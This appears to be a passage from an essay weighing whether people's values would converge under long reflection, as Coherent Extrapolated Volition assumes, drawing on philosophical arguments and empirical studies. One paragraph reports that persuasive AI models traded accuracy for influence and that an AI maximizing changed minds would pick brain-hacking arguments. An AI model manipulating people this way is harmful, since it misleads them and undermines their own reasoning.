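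Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill made a longer case against expecting agreement in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, published in August 2025. They compared reflection to a walk in which two people start from the same place. After 10 metres the two will still be close together, but after 100 miles they may be far apart, even if they set out in nearly the same direction. A difference of one degree would put them about 1.7 miles apart. Similarly, people may agree now only because nobody has reflected for very long.

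The comparison assumes that the walkers keep to their own directions. If they were both going downhill into the same valley, a longer walk would bring them together. The disagreement is easier to see with a number for how reflection changes the gap between two people's values. Suppose they reflect for the fifty years of growing up that Yudkowsky suggested in 2004, starting with a gap of 1. These figures are only illustrative:

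gap widens by 5% a year: 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 11.5

gap narrows by 5% a year: 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

One pair ends up more than eleven times as far apart as when they started, while the other pair agrees almost completely. After one year, their gaps of 1.05 and 0.95 would be hard to tell apart. We can therefore learn little from an afternoon's experiment about where a very long reflection leads, unless the same tendency continues.

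Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, had already questioned whether reflection has a fixed endpoint. He argued that you can't forever try to match the self you would become under ideal conditions, and that you have to create yourself, often here and now. If several idealized versions of you disagree, asking another version to choose between them only moves the problem. At some point you have to decide without an existing answer to rely on. Sobel and Rosati had objected that no single adviser could know every life. Carlsmith's problem remains even if the adviser knows everything, because there may be no fact to report until you make the choice that would settle the matter. An AI can't predict that choice for you unless it can predict which self you would decide to be.

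### Agreement that may run out

Moorhouse and MacAskill gave several reasons to distrust the agreement people already have. One is that health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while having different ultimate goals. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfied preferences will both pay for a hospital. Once technology lets each of them design the best possible life, the first might choose endless bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would consider nearly worthless.

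People also have practical reasons to conform, so agreement needn't come from better reasoning. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church, under heavy pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. The rise of liberal values isn't good evidence that people are getting closer to the truth, since people with modern values will naturally think history has moved in the right direction. Some victims also can't do much to correct the rest of us. Chickens can't protest and organize as people who suffered discrimination could, and engineers might design future digital minds never to complain.

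Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is a dilemma about moral truth. If there is one true morality independent of what people think, it will probably seem strange to most of them, and they may refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. If morality depends on each person's own idealized wishes, they have no shared answer to converge on. Even two people who came to believe that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences have the most of it, and what sort of brain or computer produces it most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill called these choices "free parameters" and saw no reason why different people would settle them all the same way after reflection.

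This is a strong argument against expecting everyone to choose the same best future. It is weaker against the 2004 plan, which can act on much less agreement. If extrapolated humanity wants only to cure diseases and avoid extinction, Yudkowsky's AI can do that and leave other questions open. Moorhouse and MacAskill require more agreement because they think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and a world without disease could still fall far short of that.

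They also considered trade, which can work without moral agreement. Most people might want a comfortable human civilization in the Milky Way, while a small minority wants the greatest possible total happiness. The minority could take all the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. This resembles the 2001 condition that nobody should have much reason to fight over what remains unsettled. But such a trade fails if people care about what happens in everyone else's galaxies, and people could also bargain by threatening to create Hell.

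MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments led him first to raise this estimate to nearly 10%, then to settle on between 5% and 10%. These are personal estimates, but they show that he didn't think disagreement after reflection made a good future hopeless.

### People who don't want to meet their wiser selves

Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought also doubted that people would follow their idealized wishes. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, but suspect that after countless years of moral reflection you would no longer think your partner's interests deserved special weight. You would probably buy the present anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspected that most people today would regard their idealized self as undesirably alien, expect reflection to change little, or find the idea senseless.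 They cited no survey, but their suspicion fits how people usually respond to moral arguments for giving away most of their money.

This objection differs from that of Enoch, who asked why idealized wishes should have any authority. People may understand the argument for idealization and still decline. Under Yudkowsky's plan, they can decline only if their refusal would persist after extrapolation. If fifty years of reflection would end a person's refusal, the AI would already count that person as willing.

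Wealth might make people more generous, because most people want only so much for themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill gave discouraging evidence on this. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. People might behave differently if they were a million times richer and had nobody left to compete with. But some people want more galaxies for their own sake, or more than their rivals have.

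### Would a dictator's wiser self be kind?

Oliver Habryka (April 2026) defended idealized wishes with a deliberately difficult example in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. He used "CEV" to mean one person's idealized wishes, as people now often do. He thought rulers do many of their worst deeds to stay in power, by paying off allies and crushing rivals. A Putin who had everything he wanted, feared nobody, and could make himself wiser would not need to do that. Habryka also thought most people love someone, share much of humanity's sense of beauty, and would probably want a world full of flourishing people.

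Habryka accepted that humans might diverge radically as they changed themselves, and he preferred that many people have a say. But he claimed that nearly any human's idealized wishes would lead to something much better than an empty universe or one run by an AI with inhuman values. This is a far lower standard than the single Friendly AI described in Creating Friendly AI (2001).

The worst case for his view is a ruler who enjoys cruelty. Habryka answered that a man who hates Bob can torture Bob, but has little reason to make trillions of copies of him. Some readers found this much too optimistic. One thought that many people enjoy terrorizing others for its own sake, and preferred extinction to giving Putin control of a superintelligence. Another feared that a believer might lose the belief in God that first justified sending sinners to Hell, yet still want them there because Hell had become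 part of his idea of a just world.

*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply from May 2026, drew a similar range of guesses. One commenter guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, and about 10% of those likely to end up in control. The same commenter judged that, among hereditary rulers who had lived without much pressure, about half were pretty good and the others mostly served the nobles around them. These are impressions, and a king surrounded by flatterers is a poor model for someone with an honest superintelligent adviser.

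Other commenters argued about whether the order of improvement matters, as it did for the man in 1800 who hid a runaway slave. One gave the example of beer. A person who dislikes it can learn to enjoy it and be glad, or never try it and miss nothing, so both outcomes are stable. Another replied that the order of evidence shouldn't change what an ideal reasoner believes. Under Bayes's rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds, and multiplying by 2 and then 5 gives the same result as multiplying by 5 and then 2. But no fact about beer makes either outcome a mistake, and the order of a person's experiences may well change what they want.

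### More facts and more thought

The evidence that facts can reduce disagreement is fairly good. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model that answered their specific evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This supports "knew more", since many people gave up some of their false belief once someone addressed their own reasons for it. But most of the belief remained, and the conversations were about what had happened rather than what people should want, so someone could stop believing that a government staged an attack and still hate that government.

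*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Models were more persuasive when they packed their answers with information, but the techniques that increased persuasion most also tended to make their claims less accurate. An AI that extrapolates people by exposing them to every argument would therefore need to tell good arguments from persuasive ones. Yudkowsky saw this problem and wanted to exclude arguments that merely hack the brain, using conditions that people would themselves endorse. A defender of extrapolation can say that the experiment shows why this exclusion is necessary. The experiment also shows that an AI would select the wrong arguments if it measured success by how many minds it changed.

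Philosophers are the closest example we have of people who have already thought for longer. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers and other academics moral puzzles with different wordings and in different orders. In one type of puzzle, 600 people face death, and a program will either "save 200" or let "400 die". Both wordings describe the same result, but the choice of wording changed which program people preferred, and it affected philosophers about as much as the other academics. Telling people to pause and consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effect, and philosophers who said they were experts on these questions did no better.

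This is a problem for "thought faster", in the sense of thinking better. A defender can answer that a short pause is very different from a year of thought, and that an AI could show people both wordings together and ask which judgement they wanted to keep. This would probably remove the inconsistency, but a sceptic can reply that the judgement people keep might still depend on which wording they saw first.

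Philosophers also still disagree about moral theory after decades of study. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, in which 1,785 philosophers answered questions on a hundred topics. About 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics (which starts from good character), 32% towards deontology (which starts from duties) and 31% towards consequentialism (which judges acts by their results). Respondents could choose more than one.

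The philosophers agreed more on what to do than on moral theory. About 63% would turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, and only 13% would not. About 75% thought capital punishment impermissible, while 18% thought it permissible. This is more encouraging for the 2004 plan, which needs people to agree on actions but not on theories. But 48% thought eating meat was acceptable, while 45% rejected it, including those who also rejected other animal products. Philosophers also chose the same profession and usually have similar educations, so they may have agreed on some of these questions before they studied philosophy. A better test would follow a varied group of people from before they studied ethics until long afterwards.

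### Growing up together, for a weekend or for forty years

Conversation can bring people closer. In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to read balanced briefings, question experts and discuss five major issues in moderated groups. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) reports that, compared with a control group, Republicans and Democrats moved closer on the most divisive policies and came to dislike each other less. Because the participants received facts, heard arguments and spent time together all at once, the experiment can't separate the effects of knowing more from those of growing up together.

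An AI can do some of the mediator's work. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to read the opinions of small groups in Britain and write a statement the whole group might accept. The members criticized the statement and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Because living people approved the statements themselves, as Goertzel had wanted, the result is better evidence for his kind of blending than for acting on predicted wishes. People may also endorse a well-written statement because it leaves out what they disagree about.

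Whether discussion brings people together depends a great deal on who takes part. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007) had small groups in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group was drawn entirely from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. Members of each group came to agree more with each other, but the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Discussion therefore widened the gap between the two sides, whereas discussion in mixed, moderated groups had narrowed it.

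An AI needs a precise definition of "together" before it can extrapolate what people would want if they had grown up together. If everyone grows up in one well-moderated conversation, the AI may predict agreement. If they grow up among the friends they would choose, it may predict several camps, each more certain than before. A defender of Coherent Extrapolated Volition can reasonably prefer the shared conversation, because it exposes people to reasons they would otherwise miss. But a programmer who chooses it has already decided that exposure to outsiders is an improvement, and some religious communities would disagree.

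Moorhouse and MacAskill mentioned a trend in the World Values Survey, a series of polls in many countries, towards secular values and self-expression as societies grow richer. In *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analyzed answers to the same survey from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. They found that the countries' values had moved further apart. The gap grew most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighboring countries, however, had become more similar.

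A defender of convergence could say that countries are following the same path at different speeds. If one country's acceptance of divorce rises from 20% to 80% while another's stays at 20%, the gap grows by 60 points, but it may close when the second country catches up. Most of the people surveyed have also been far from fully informed or free to reflect, and many live under governments that punish dissent. A sceptic can point to the regional pattern. If neighboring countries make each other more alike while regions diverge, more contact could leave the world with several stable moralities. Forty years of data can't show whether the divergence is temporary or permanent, and the survey records people's current values, which are only the starting point for extrapolation in Yudkowsky's plan.
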